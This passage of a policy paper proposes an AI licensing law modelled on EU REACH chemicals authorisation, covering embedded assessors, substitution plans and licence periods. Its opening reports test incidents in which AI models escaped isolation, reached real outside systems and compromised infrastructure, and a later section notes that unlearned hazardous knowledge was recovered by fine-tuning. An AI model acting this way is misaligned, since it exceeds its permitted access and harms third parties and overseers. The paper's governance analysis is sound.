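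That incident was one of several in which cybersecurity tests reached outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four others, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to third parties' systems. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the real internet. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how models operating with reduced safeguards got round the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

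A licensing authority that orders tests with the safeguards off would face the same danger. It should therefore require any permitted test to include isolation, live monitoring and an independent check of the network.

The incidents are also ambiguous evidence of the models' aims. A model that breaks into a computer it believes to be simulated has done roughly what the testers asked. Anthropic still judged the behaviour in its four incidents misaligned, because the models discounted signs that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt at concealment. Another developer could have reported the same transcripts as a configuration error.

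Anthropic's search for such incidents also shows that a developer can overlook evidence in its own records. It first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It had missed a set of transcripts with internet access, which contained a fourth, and discovered this only while assembling material METR had requested, before METR had assessed anything. It then searched some 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged in the first stage of that search, and found no others of similar severity.

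### What outside assessors may see and publish

Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders who test only the finished model start too late. The behaviour behind the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development, and many risks depend on how a company monitors its models and responds to warnings. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it offers embedded evaluations, but the incident supports its argument.

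春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that in October 2026 Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to tools and systems as its own risk assessors, along with company hardware and office space. Anthropic gave up its veto over what they publish. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. The table compares three of the arrangements.

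| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and period | Six people, from October 2026 | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Access | Nearly the same as Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety case documents |
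| Company's control over reports | Can redact but not veto | Can request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |
| What the assessor can disclose about limits | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it | How redactions affect its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI declined, and how that affected its conclusions |

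A developer with the right to redact an assessment can remove most of the evidence a reader would need to check it. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster, which is plausible, but outsiders cannot check whether the evidence supports the conclusions. METR acknowledges that much of the evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

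OpenAI's Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, but critics find the November terms much narrower. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale. She objects that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the organisations seem able to talk to employees. Apollo must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI has not already approved. It also cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though it can report a refusal to confirm. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

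The terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* suggest how a regulator could scrutinise an applicant's confidential information without making it all public. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, accepts no payment from OpenAI beyond computing, equipment and workspace. It will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Under a licensing law, such findings could go to the authority, which would decide what to make public. The authority should also choose the assessors. OpenAI selected its own and can reject individual Transluce staff, whereas a REACH applicant has no say in who sits on the expert committees.

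Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors verify or falsify the developer's specific safety claims. This suits a licence well, because the authority would receive a finding on each step of the safety case. Assessors should also be able to look for dangers that the developer left out of its claims.

### Why weighing costs and benefits is fragile

An AI law could copy the socio-economic route in REACH and weigh benefits against risks, but the result would often depend on a probability that nobody can estimate well. If B is the benefit of a release and L is the loss from a catastrophe, the two balance at a probability of

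break-even probability = B ÷ L

Suppose that releasing a model would bring benefits of $200 million and could cause a catastrophe with losses of $10 billion. The benefits exceed the expected loss only if the release raises the probability of catastrophe by less than 2 percentage points, so the applicant also has to estimate the probability without the release. For a new capability, estimates of the increase from 0.01 to 10 percentage points could all be credible. The benefits would exceed the expected loss at the low end of that range but not at the high end.

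| Added probability of catastrophe | Expected loss | Compared with benefits of $200 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $1 million | Grant: benefits are 200 times the loss |
| 2% | $200 million | Break-even |
| 10% | $1 billion | Refuse: loss is five times the benefits |

If the estimates are combined, the decision also depends on how they are averaged. The ordinary average of 0.01% and 10% is about 5%, which means a refusal. Some forecasters prefer the geometric average for probabilities spread over several orders of magnitude, and at about 0.3% it would allow a licence. The size of the loss is also uncertain. If it could be $100 billion, the break-even probability falls to 0.2%, and the licence would be refused under either average.

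The cancer calculation for the plating company APPH was much more robust. The benefits exceeded the estimated harm by so much that the result would have been the same even if the risk had been underestimated tenfold. The risk estimate also came from studies of exposed workers. No comparable record exists for catastrophes caused by AI, and compiling one would require such catastrophes to happen.

An authority should still examine benefits, for example to decide which users most need a capability. But when credible estimates fall on both sides of the break-even point, the applicant has not shown that the benefits outweigh the risk. If the authority accepted a favourable estimate as proof in such a case, the outcome would depend on which expert the applicant hired.

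### Whether the rule amounts to a ban

Opponents of licensing argue that nobody can prove an AI model safe, so a rule that puts the burden of proof on the developer is really a ban. Documents from 2026 strengthen their case. OpenAI regards rigorous safety cases as something to work towards, and METR thought the risk was low but still found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. A ban would also deprive defenders of a tool for finding flaws, while attackers could turn to models from countries without a licensing law.

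Whether an applicant could get a licence depends largely on the standard of proof. The EU courts let the European Commission accept only negligible uncertainty about chemicals, and Anthropic's August report would almost certainly have failed that standard. An authority that required only that the risk was probably low could have accepted the report. A legislature that copied the chemicals standard might therefore unintentionally impose a ban.

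Britain's Health and Safety Executive has long treated a one in 10,000 yearly risk of death as the most that an industrial activity should normally impose on a member of the public, and one in a million as broadly acceptable. An AI law could set a similar limit on the chance of a catastrophe. An applicant whose risk was below the limit would get a licence without a comparison of costs and benefits, as on the adequate control route in REACH.

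The applicant could not measure a one in 10,000 chance directly, so the authority would have to translate the limit into results that a developer can achieve. It might require, say, that 20 professional testers with 100 hours each fail to get a working exploit past the safeguards. Passing this test would not prove that the probability is below the limit, and the authority would have to use judgement to set the numbers and revise them later. But developers would know what the test required, and some could pass it.

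An applicant can also apply for a narrower licence. For example, a hospital software company may want verified staff to use a model on isolated computers to search the company's own code. It has to show who has access, that the model cannot reach other systems and that somebody reviews what the model does, but not that the model would be safe if anyone could use it. The objection is therefore much weaker against licences for access than against licences for public release.

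An applicant could also meet the burden by comparing its model with those already available. If anyone can download a model that finds and exploits the same flaws, releasing one more adds little risk. Anthropic made this argument in June about the demonstration with Fable 5. But each release could become the baseline for the next, so that many small increases in risk add up to a large one. The authority could limit this by comparing every applicant's model with those available on a fixed date, and by ignoring models that their developers can still withdraw.

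Some models would still fail. A developer probably could not make a convincing safety case for publishing the parameters of a model far better at attacking software than anything already available. The law would then ban that release, but preventing such releases is a large part of the reason for requiring a licence.

### Small firms and costly dossiers

Expensive dossiers could also protect the largest companies from competition. Anthropic's August report is 186 pages long. Apollo's pilot alone takes two person-years of work if its six assessors are full-time for the four months. A start-up cannot easily match this, and an established developer may favour a rule that its rivals cannot afford to meet.

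Few start-ups would have to prepare a dossier, because most build products on another company's model and the developer's licence could cover them. A firm that trains a highly capable model from scratch already spends heavily on computing, so the dossier would add modestly to its costs. The objection that a dossier is too burdensome is stronger for a small firm that fine-tunes a downloaded model for security work, because it might need a full safety case for a model that cost little to make. The objection also applies to academic groups and security companies seeking access, especially if large developers have already hired most of the qualified assessors.

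Lowering the standard for these applicants would be a mistake, since a dangerous model does the same damage whoever made it. Experience with chemicals suggests that reducing fees would not help much, because collecting the evidence costs more than the fee. The authority could instead run the capability tests itself at a low fixed price and pay for them with a levy on large developers. For common uses, such as checking a client's software with the client's permission, it could publish a standard safety case. Each security company would then have to prove only its identity, its client's consent and its compliance with the stated conditions.

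## Requiring a plan to switch to a safer alternative

REACH authorisations are meant to be temporary. Under Article 55, companies should progressively replace substances of very high concern wherever an alternative is technically and economically viable. Every applicant must look for an alternative, and some must also submit a substitution plan that commits them to a timetable for the switch. An AI law could require the same of companies that develop or use a model with a hazardous capability, if a safer model could do the job.

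### When an applicant needs a plan

An applicant needs a plan if its analysis shows that a suitable alternative is available. Until 2019 this duty had little effect on the socio-economic route, because the authorities considered only whether an alternative was feasible for the applicant. The European Commission had to refuse the application if there was a feasible alternative, so only applicants that did not need a plan could get an authorisation by this route.

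In the lead pigments case, the General Court distinguished between alternatives that are generally available and those that a particular applicant can use. The European Commission's note on the judgment, *Assessment of Alternatives* (2020), sets out the consequences. The table covers cases where the benefits of the use outweigh its risks.

| Is there a suitable alternative? | Outcome on the socio-economic route |
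|---|---|
| None in the EU | Authorisation possible without a plan |
| Yes, but not feasible for the applicant or its customers | Authorisation possible only with a plan |
| Yes, and feasible for the applicant | Refusal |

To count as available in general, an alternative must be safer than the listed substance and technically and economically feasible in the EU. Suppliers must be able to produce enough of it and sell it legally. Companies must be able to use it by the sunset date, or by the date of the Commission's decision if the application was late. An alternative still in development does not count, even at an advanced stage.

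The plan must list the steps towards the switch, with a timetable and reasons for it. It must also explain what could cause delays and consider how to limit them. The steps can include research to make an existing alternative work for the applicant.

Oddly, a company doesn't need a plan if no alternative exists anywhere, even though it may go on using the substance the longest. Some companies in this position submit a plan anyway, because it can help justify a long licence.

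### A plan for aircraft parts

APPH, the plating company in Runcorn, submitted a plan with its British application, and Casale's decision summarises it. The company plates landing gear, hydraulic units and flight controls with chromium.

APPH shortlisted two alternatives, both forms of thermal spraying, in which a jet of hot gas fires coating material at the part. It chose them because they are easy to apply and it could design new equipment around them. One burns fuel with oxygen and the other uses air, but neither was ready to replace chromium. Nobody told the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) of a feasible alternative during the consultation.

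APPH's plan has four stages: redesigning the parts, retesting them to show that they still qualify for use, obtaining certification and its customers' approval, and introducing the new product standards and ensuring that its suppliers comply with them. The company asked for a 12-year licence, which it called the minimum it needed, but said that the whole plan could take up to 20 years. HSE agreed that 20 years was more likely and still found the plan credible for a 12-year licence. APPH will therefore probably need a renewal in 2036.

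The European Commission says a substitution plan obliges a company to carry out the steps in it. But APPH's licence conditions cover only protective measures and monitoring what workers inhale, and none requires it to finish any stage of its redesign by a given date. If the redesign ran five years late, HSE could raise this at the renewal, but APPH would not have broken a condition. An AI authority could avoid this weakness by writing the main milestones into the licence.

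An authority should also be sceptical of companies' estimates of what switching would cost. When Sweden banned the solvent trichloroethylene in the 1990s, companies that had already replaced it reported a median cost of €0.60 per kilogram, while those seeking permission to keep using it estimated €4.80. Some of the companies seeking permission probably had more difficult cleaning to do, but they also had an interest in giving a high estimate.

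### Whether authorisation causes substitution

Companies have given up large amounts of listed substances since 2010, but authorisation may not be the reason, because a recession, pressure from customers or another law can have the same effect. ECHA tried to isolate authorisation's effect in *Causal impacts of the REACH Authorisation process on the use of substances* (2021), using Swedish records of 97 hazardous substances from 1992 to 2016. By 2016, 36 of them were on the Authorisation List and the other 61 were only on the Candidate List. ECHA constructed a weighted average of the 61 that followed the same trend as the 36 before they were listed, and used it to estimate what would have happened to the 36 without listing.

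The average difference in the natural logarithm of the volumes was −0.528, which converts to a percentage as follows:

reduction = 1 − e^(−0.528) = 0.41, or 41%

The 90% confidence interval runs from 3% to 64%, so the true effect could be very small or very large. The estimate leaves out any effect of the Candidate List, because the comparison substances were on it too. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Effect of some legal interventions under REACH and CLP* (2019) also found considerable reductions in the Nordic countries but was cautious about drawing firm conclusions.

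ECHA's *Changes of market volumes of chemicals subject to authorisation in 2010-21* (2022) estimates that the combined volume of 34 listed substances fell by 45% across the EU, but ECHA could not show what caused the fall. Companies do not have to report volumes every year, so ECHA filled many gaps with estimates. Coal tar pitch alone made up about 70% of the total in 2010, so the total does not show the large differences between substances.

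| Substance | Change in EU volume, 2010–21 | What else is known |
|---|---|---|
| Five phthalates, which soften plastics | About −90% | A restriction on four of them took effect in 2020; use of other plasticisers grew |
| Trichloroethylene, a solvent | About −95% | Many metal-cleaning firms moved to a similar solvent |
| Chromium trioxide, used in plating | About −40% | More than half of this fall came before the 2017 sunset date |
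| HBCDD, a flame retardant | −100% | Makers of insulating foam moved to a polymer |

Companies' accounts suggest that authorisation matters, though less than restriction. ECHA contacted 554 companies and industry associations for *Impacts of REACH restriction and authorisation on substitution in the EU* (2020), and 96 companies replied. When asked what had led them to substitute, they named restriction in 19% of their answers, authorisation in 15% and customer demand in 13%. Chromium trioxide was proving hard to replace. Of 32 answers about it, five reported a completed switch, 11 a switch in progress, ten a plan to switch and six no plans. The companies that replied may not be typical, and some may have exaggerated the difficulties out of frustration with the procedure.

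### Replacement, closure and relocation

A fall in volume could mean that companies found something safer, or that they closed or moved abroad. ECHA reviewed the first 24 licensed uses to reach the end of their term. Nobody applied to renew 16 of them, and the combined volume of the other eight fell from 12,190 tonnes a year to 587 (a note in the same study gives 900). ECHA takes this as strong evidence of substitution, but companies that had stopped production would not have applied for renewal either.

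ECHA also treats a lack of applications to use a listed substance as a sign of substitution. By August 2022, 25 listed substances had no applications, but companies had registered only five of them in 2010.

Glassmakers on the Venetian island of Murano used arsenic trioxide until the EU listed it. The Italian government set up a research programme, which found a substitute based on antimony compounds. Some glassmakers adopted alternatives and kept their product, while others stopped making the kind of glass that needed arsenic. Both responses benefited the neighbours, as the concentration of arsenic in the island's air fell by 98%.

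In another case, a company used less than 10 kilograms a year of the solvent 1,2-dichloroethane to develop a cancer treatment. Its foreign owner moved production out of the EU because it found the application process too uncertain. The solvent remained in use outside the EU, which lost the expertise.

Plans are most credible when the applicant already has an alternative and needs time to introduce it. This was true of 64 of the 270 uses for which ECHA's committees had drafted opinions by December 2020. The companies using HBCDD were in this position and had stopped using it by 2016.

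### Regrettable substitution

Regrettable substitution means replacing a hazardous chemical with one that is about as harmful. Trichloroethylene, which companies have used to degrease metal parts, is a well-studied example. *Substitution of trichloroethylene in metal parts cleaning in the European Union* (Andersson and Slunge, 2021) reports a survey of former users that received 19 usable replies, mostly from British firms. Twelve firms had moved to perchloroethylene, some in combination with other methods, and two had moved to methylene chloride. One had stopped cleaning metal. The EU classifies trichloroethylene as a substance that may cause cancer and both replacements as suspected carcinogens.

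Perchloroethylene was popular because it is so similar to the old solvent that most firms could keep their machines. Adapting a machine for it cost €12,400 on average. Three firms that moved to alcohols spent between €25,000 and €800,000. Firms usually switched to avoid applying for or renewing an authorisation.

Some firms used perchloroethylene in older open-top machines, which expose workers to more vapour. The licences for trichloroethylene had covered only closed machines, so firms that switched no longer had to meet that condition. Andersson and Slunge concluded that the switch brought marginal health benefits at best. Their sample is small and consists mainly of firms that were slow to change. In a peer-reviewed paper on the same survey, *REACH authorisation and the substitution of hazardous chemicals* (2022), Slunge, Andersson and Sterner also judged the improvement fairly limited.

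In *Impacts of REACH authorisation of trichloroethylene* (2022), ECHA is more positive about the listing, which it considers the main reason for the fall in use. But it warns that risks from the alternatives could offset part of the gain, and recommends regulating related substances together. In *The implementation of the substitution principle in European chemical legislation* (2023), Slunge, Miguel and Lindahl list phthalates and bisphenol A among the documented cases of the same problem. ECHA has concluded that two of the plasticisers that replaced the listed phthalates may themselves need an EU-wide restriction.

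Companies could also have switched from chromium trioxide to barium chromate, which contains hexavalent chromium too but needed no licence because it was not on the Authorisation List. In 2025 ECHA proposed a restriction that would replace authorisation for hexavalent chromium. According to the National Law Review, ECHA included barium chromate to prevent regrettable substitution. ChemLinked, a compliance news service, reports that the proposal also covers salts that differ only in their proportions or water content. ECHA's socio-economic committee has since agreed a draft opinion on the 13 named compounds, according to the EU Chemicals Platform's *Public consultation opens on a proposed EU restriction of hexavalent chromium* (2026).

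### What could replace a hazardous AI model

A substitute for a hazardous AI model would do the user's work without the hazardous capability. As with coatings, whether a substitute exists depends on the use. For example, a shop that wants a chatbot to answer customers' questions does not need a model that can break into computers.

The simplest substitute is a narrower model. A company that wants to detect fraudulent emails can train a small model to do only that. Narrow models work less well for open-ended jobs such as programming, where much of a general model's usefulness comes from its broad knowledge. If a developer makes a "narrow" product by fine-tuning a general model, the hazardous capability may still be there.

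Developers can also try to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model, which researchers call unlearning. Nathaniel Li and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, tested this with multiple-choice questions on hazardous subjects. Their method cut one model's score on the biology questions from about 64% to 31%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and barely affected its general knowledge. But in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), Jakub Łucki and colleagues showed that the knowledge was largely still there, recovering most of the hazardous abilities by fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples. An authority should therefore accept unlearning as substitution only if the ability does not return after further training.

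A developer can also put filters around the same model, as Anthropic did when it offered Fable 5 alongside Mythos 5. In REACH terms, the filters are a protective measure, like ventilation over a plating bath, because the hazard remains and safety depends on the filters working. A developer applying to release Fable should therefore present its filters in the safety case and not as a substitute. For a customer seeking access to Mythos, however, Fable is a real alternative, and the authority could ask why Fable would not be enough.

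### Leaving hazardous material out of training

A developer can instead filter the training data so that the model never learns the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters after removing text related to biological threats. The filtered models performed as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tasks. They also resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text intended to restore the missing knowledge. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so a filtered model with access to a search engine may be less safe than its test scores suggest.

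In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from training data instead of whole documents. They used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Filtering became more effective as the models grew. For the largest models, reaching a given level of medical ability would take about 7,000 times as much computing with filtered data as with unfiltered data. Those models were still far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

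Hacking skills seem harder to filter out. In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro after removing material on cyberattacks from its training data. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so filtering removed about a sixth of the gain the new model would otherwise have made (9.5 of 57.5 points).

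The result looks better if the aim is to make attacks less reliable, since the failure rate doubled from 9.5% to 19%. But an attacker can often try again, and a model that passes 81% of a hacking test is hardly a safe substitute. Moonshot published the model's parameters in November, so attackers can also try to restore the lost ability through fine-tuning.

Hacking probably differs from biology in depending less on rare facts. Much of it consists of reading code, noticing mistakes and testing ideas, which a model also learns from ordinary programming. A developer that removed enough training material to prevent hacking might end up with a model that programs poorly. For biological weapons, more of the critical knowledge may be in specialist texts that few other users need.

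### A substitution plan for an AI user

A plan to switch AI models would make most sense for a company that uses a hazardous model for more tasks than it needs to. Suppose a software company has a licence for a model like Mythos and uses it for all its programming, although only its security team needs the hacking ability. Its plan could move the other programmers to a safer model. The times in the table are illustrative.

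| Stage | What the company must do | Time after the licence begins |
|---|---|---|
| Compare | Give both models the same sample of ordinary programming work | 2 months |
| Check the hazard | Show that the substitute stays below the authority's capability threshold, including after fine-tuning | 3 months |
| Switch | Move the ordinary work and close those employees' access to the hazardous model | 6 months |
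| Report | List the work that still needs the hazardous model and explain why | Before renewal |

The hazard check is meant to prevent regrettable substitution. Without it, the company could replace a licensed model with an unlisted one that hacks almost as well, much as metal-cleaning firms turned to perchloroethylene. The authority should also check for other hazards, because a model that is poor at hacking might still help someone make a pathogen.

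The authority would also have to decide how much performance the company should give up. Under the Commission's test for chemicals, an applicant has to accept somewhat worse performance if it can manage with reasonable extra effort. The company should normally switch even if the safer model takes longer or needs more correction by programmers, but a model that fails at an essential part of the work is not a suitable substitute.

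A developer applying to release a finished model cannot filter the training data without training the model again. Its plan could instead commit it to filtering the data for its next model, or to offering a narrower version by a set date. An authority that licensed training could ask about filtering earlier, when filtering would cost much less.

### When the user needs the dangerous ability

Regulators can ask for substitutes under REACH because a chemical's hazard is usually separate from its usefulness. Chromium plating is valuable because it is hard, and a hard coating does not have to come from a process that causes cancer. In cyber defence, the hazardous capability is also the useful one. A security company hired to break into a bank's systems before criminals do needs a model that can find and exploit flaws. Pesticides pose a similar problem because they have to be toxic to the pests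 they target.

One possible compromise is a model that finds software flaws but cannot write working exploits. This would serve some defenders, particularly those who check their own software and can examine each result. But a working exploit proves that a flaw is real and shows how serious it is. Without that proof, maintainers may waste time on false alarms while a serious flaw goes unrepaired.

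REACH also counts a different technology as an alternative, and the same could apply to AI. Some programming languages prevent common memory errors, and older testing tools find flaws by feeding a program large numbers of unusual inputs. A company that maintains its own software could plan to rewrite the most exposed parts in a safer language, which would reduce its need for a hazardous model. But rewriting a large system can take years, and attackers can exploit the old code in the meantime. A security company cannot commit to a rewrite, because the software belongs to its clients.

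An authority should not require these users to plan to give up the capability. If it did, applicants would promise a switch that neither they nor the authority believed in, or defenders would lose the tool while attackers kept theirs. The authority could instead require applicants to show, for each task, why safer models fall short, and to repeat the comparison at each renewal. Until a substitute exists, safety would depend on who has access and how closely the company supervises the model's work.

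## Setting the length and conditions of a licence

REACH authorisations have a review period and usually set conditions on how the holder may use the substance and what it must monitor. An AI licence would need both, but its review period would have to be shorter than a plating shop's, because the evidence behind the licence can go out of date within months.

### Four, seven or twelve years

In June 2013 RAC and SEAC agreed to recommend a "short", "normal" or "long" review period in each opinion, according to ECHA's *RAC and SEAC agree jointly on the main principle* (2013). They later set these at four, seven and 12 years. Seven years roughly matches an ordinary investment cycle. The committees may recommend 12 if a company can sensibly switch only when it replaces long-lived equipment, or if a substitute would need lengthy certification, as with aircraft parts. They tend to recommend four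 when a substitute seems close or when they have doubts about the evidence. The applicant proposes and justifies a period, but the Commission makes the final decision.

The European Commission's list of decisions contains examples of the standard periods. Two zinc producers, Boliden Kokkola and Nordenhamer Zinkhütte, may use arsenic trioxide until 21 May 2027, exactly 12 years after its sunset date. AVX, an electronics manufacturer, received a seven-year period for a plasticiser in 2019. One decision can also set several expiry dates. In 2026 the Commission issued 12 authorisation numbers to the medical company Baxter and others for another plasticiser, eight running until December 2031 and four until December 2028.

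### Three decisions from 2026

The Commission announces each decision in a short notice in the EU's Official Journal. The table compares two of these notices with the April draft for the German platers STI Deutschland and Hartchrom Teikuro. All three are partial grants, meaning the Commission licensed less than the company asked for.

| | Castelcrom, Italy | Société Française de Galvanoplastie, France | The German platers (draft) |
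|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed use of chromium trioxide | Etching and chrome plating for the car industry | Etching small plastic items for cosmetics | Functional plating of products listed in an annex |
| Expiry date | 1 July 2030 | 1 July 2030 | 20 November 2035 |
| Conditions | Not in the notice | Not in the notice | Exposure and emission measurements, urine tests, respirator checks, studies of automation |
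| What the grant left out | Not in the notice | Not in the notice | "Other industrial applications" beyond the annex |

The European Commission's notice for Castelcrom gives only the legal ground for the socio-economic route, and the notice for the French company uses identical wording. To find out what the Commission refused Castelcrom, readers have to compare its application with the full decision. An AI authority should also publish the refused part of an application, so that other developers could learn where the limits are.

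The German draft sets the expiry date exactly 12 years after the two firms applied. More than two of those years had passed by April 2026, so the licence would last about nine and a half years.

Other chromium trioxide decisions from 2026, including the full grants to Doureca and Artech, also use the date 1 July 2030. CDX, a regulatory news service, reports that the Commission extended many older chromium authorisations to the same day in a single decision. EcoMundo's *European Commission Outlines Transition Towards Restriction of Chromium (VI) Substances under REACH* explains that ECHA's proposed restriction on these substances was expected in 2027, and that the authorities were unlikely to finish processing new renewal reports before then. The Commission therefore probably based the shared date more on the planned restriction than on each company's evidence. Extending the old licences saves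 everyone work if the restriction arrives on time, but a delay would give companies years of use that nobody examined.

### Renewal and early withdrawal

The review report is due 18 months before the period ends and requires less than a new application. Under Article 61, in the REACH chapter *Granting of authorisations* (2018), the holder can rely on its original application for anything that has not changed. The holder must always update its analysis of alternatives, including any relevant research, and add a substitution plan if a suitable alternative has become available. It must also update the socio-economic analysis unless it can show that the risk is adequately controlled.

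If the Commission reopens an authorisation early, it must give the holder a deadline to respond. It can then amend or withdraw the authorisation if doing so is proportionate and it would not have granted the authorisation in the new circumstances. Breaches of certain air or water quality standards can also lead to a review. If the EU's law on persistent organic pollutants later bans or restricts the use, the Commission must withdraw the authorisation.

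Holders applied to renew only a third of the first licensed uses to reach the end of their term. Gruppo Colle, the wool dyer, lost its licence at renewal, but a renewed licence isn't necessarily shorter than the one before it. According to the *ADCR bonding primers UK REACH authorisation decision report*, a consortium of aerospace and defence companies in Britain may use primers containing strontium chromate for another 12 years, until January 2038. The ban on that substance took effect in January 2019, so the earlier licence had covered about seven years.

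Longer terms at renewal are to be expected because the companies that could switch easily have already done so, but longer terms also weaken the pressure to find a substitute. The consortium has little reason to hurry, since its next report on these primers is not due until July 2036. For a related product, the *ADCR wash primers UK REACH authorisation decision report* records that the companies submitted their report on 17 July 2024, five days before the deadline.

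### Monitoring and inspection

The conditions in the European Commission's German draft are fairly demanding. At least once a year, the firms would have to measure the chromium in workplace air and in their emissions. They would also have to test workers' urine before the first shift of a working week and after the last. They would have to record their attempts to persuade customers to accept chromium-free products, and explain why any customer refused. But they would hand over these records only when applying for renewal or if the German authorities asked for them.

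The draft also sets out the urine tests twice, in consecutive paragraphs, and later paragraphs refer to the wrong paragraph numbers. Read literally, the duty to keep monitoring records and give them to the authorities does not cover the yearly measurements of workplace air. The Commission may have corrected this before adopting the decision. If it did not, a company could argue that it has no legal duty to give those measurements to an inspector.

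In 2021, national inspectors in 28 countries checked 404 companies that sold or used listed substances and found at least one breach at 40% of them. ECHA's *REF-9 project report on enforcement of compliance with REACH authorisation obligations* (2023) notes that this rate is higher than usual for EU chemicals law. The sample was not representative, and several large chromium authorisations had come into force only months earlier.

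Only 3% of the inspections found a company with no permission. The usual problem was a company that had permission but did not follow the conditions, especially a downstream user relying on a supplier's licence. Among downstream users, 30% had not carried out the required monitoring, and about one in five inspections found a failure to notify ECHA properly. Companies with their own authorisation generally met 80% to 90% of the requirements, though only about 70% of the additional conditions. They knew the conditions from their own applications, while downstream users depend on safety data sheets from their suppliers. In 35% of inspections, the company received relevant information only after an inspector intervened.

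Companies that broke the rules faced little risk of a serious penalty. The authorities took 254 enforcement measures, of which 133 were written or verbal advice and 17 were fines. They referred ten cases to prosecutors or filed criminal complaints. According to ClientEarth's report *Catch them ‘cause you can* (Duguy, Schenten and colleagues, 2024), the Commission confirmed that it had never withdrawn an authorisation because a company had broken its conditions. Member states have to report to the Commission on enforcement only every five years, so it may not hear of a breach until long afterwards.

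Duguy and colleagues argue that the Commission can withdraw an authorisation for a serious breach, because a body with the power to grant a licence can normally revoke it. This seems reasonable, but Article 61 does not mention breaches of conditions and the Commission has not tested the argument. An AI law should list such breaches as a ground for withdrawal. It should also require licence holders to submit monitoring results without being asked, so that the authority sees the evidence even if it does not suspect a problem.

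### How long an AI licence should last

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out. People could solve all of them, while leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. If a developer had received a four-year licence in March on REACH terms, its first renewal report would not be due until September 2028.

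The puzzles do not measure hazardous capabilities, and most of the improvement came from new models, which would need their own licences. But better software can make a licensed model more capable. The same version of Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models.

A licence that expires on a fixed date forces the developer to test the model again, even if nobody has noticed a problem. Twelve months seems a reasonable starting point for a public release, with a renewal report due after nine. An access licence for one fixed model on isolated computers could last two years, since fewer things can change. A training licence could end with the training run. These periods are much shorter than those under REACH, so the authority would have to work faster than the Commission. The European Ombudsman found that the Commission took 14.5 months on average to prepare draft decisions that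 were due in three.

A licence could also expire when the developer changes the model. This would tie the permission to the version that the authority examined, but developers update their models often. If every update ended the licence, they might delay repairing a safety flaw to avoid reapplying. EU medicines law handles a similar problem by letting companies notify the regulator of minor changes while requiring approval for major ones. An AI authority could do the same, provided it treats weaker safeguards as a major change even when the model stays the same.

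A third option is to reopen the licence after an event such as a serious incident or a jump in measured ability. The events have to be easy to recognise, or the developer and the authority will argue about whether one has occurred. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, by the legal research organisation LawAI, criticises California's reporting law because three of its four categories of incident require physical harm (or, in one category, very large financial losses). The fourth depends on a judgement about catastrophic risk. LawAI would instead require reports of observable events, such as a model getting round its developer's controls or attacking a computer system on its own, whether or not anyone is harmed. The same events could be grounds for reopening a licence.

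A jump in ability needs a numerical definition. Suppose that a model wrote working exploits for six of the 50 programs in the authority's test when it received its licence, and for 12 of 50 new programs a year later. The rise from 12% to 24% could still be chance:

standard error = √(0.12 × 0.88 ÷ 50 + 0.24 × 0.76 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.076

The increase of 0.12 is about 1.6 times the standard error, which is below the factor of about two that statisticians usually look for. A rise to 15 programs would be 2.3 times the standard error. The authority could reopen the licence at 15, or use more programs to detect smaller changes.

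The methods work best together, with the licence ending or reopening at whichever point comes first. The times below are illustrative.

| What happens | Effect on the licence |
|---|---|
| Twelve months pass | It lapses unless the developer has applied for renewal |
| The developer makes a minor update | It continues after the developer notifies the authority and repeats the capability test |
| The developer brings out a new model or weakens the safeguards | The developer needs a new licence or an amendment first |
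| Measured ability jumps | The authority reviews the licence within 30 days |
| The developer promptly reports a serious incident | The authority reviews the licence within 14 days and suspends it only if the danger continues |
| The developer conceals a serious incident | The authority can withdraw the licence after a hearing |

The last two rows differ because developers would have a strong reason not to report incidents if doing so automatically ended their licences. LawAI suggests protecting companies from sanctions when they report incidents, as aviation regulators do. The authority should still be able to suspend a model that remains dangerous.

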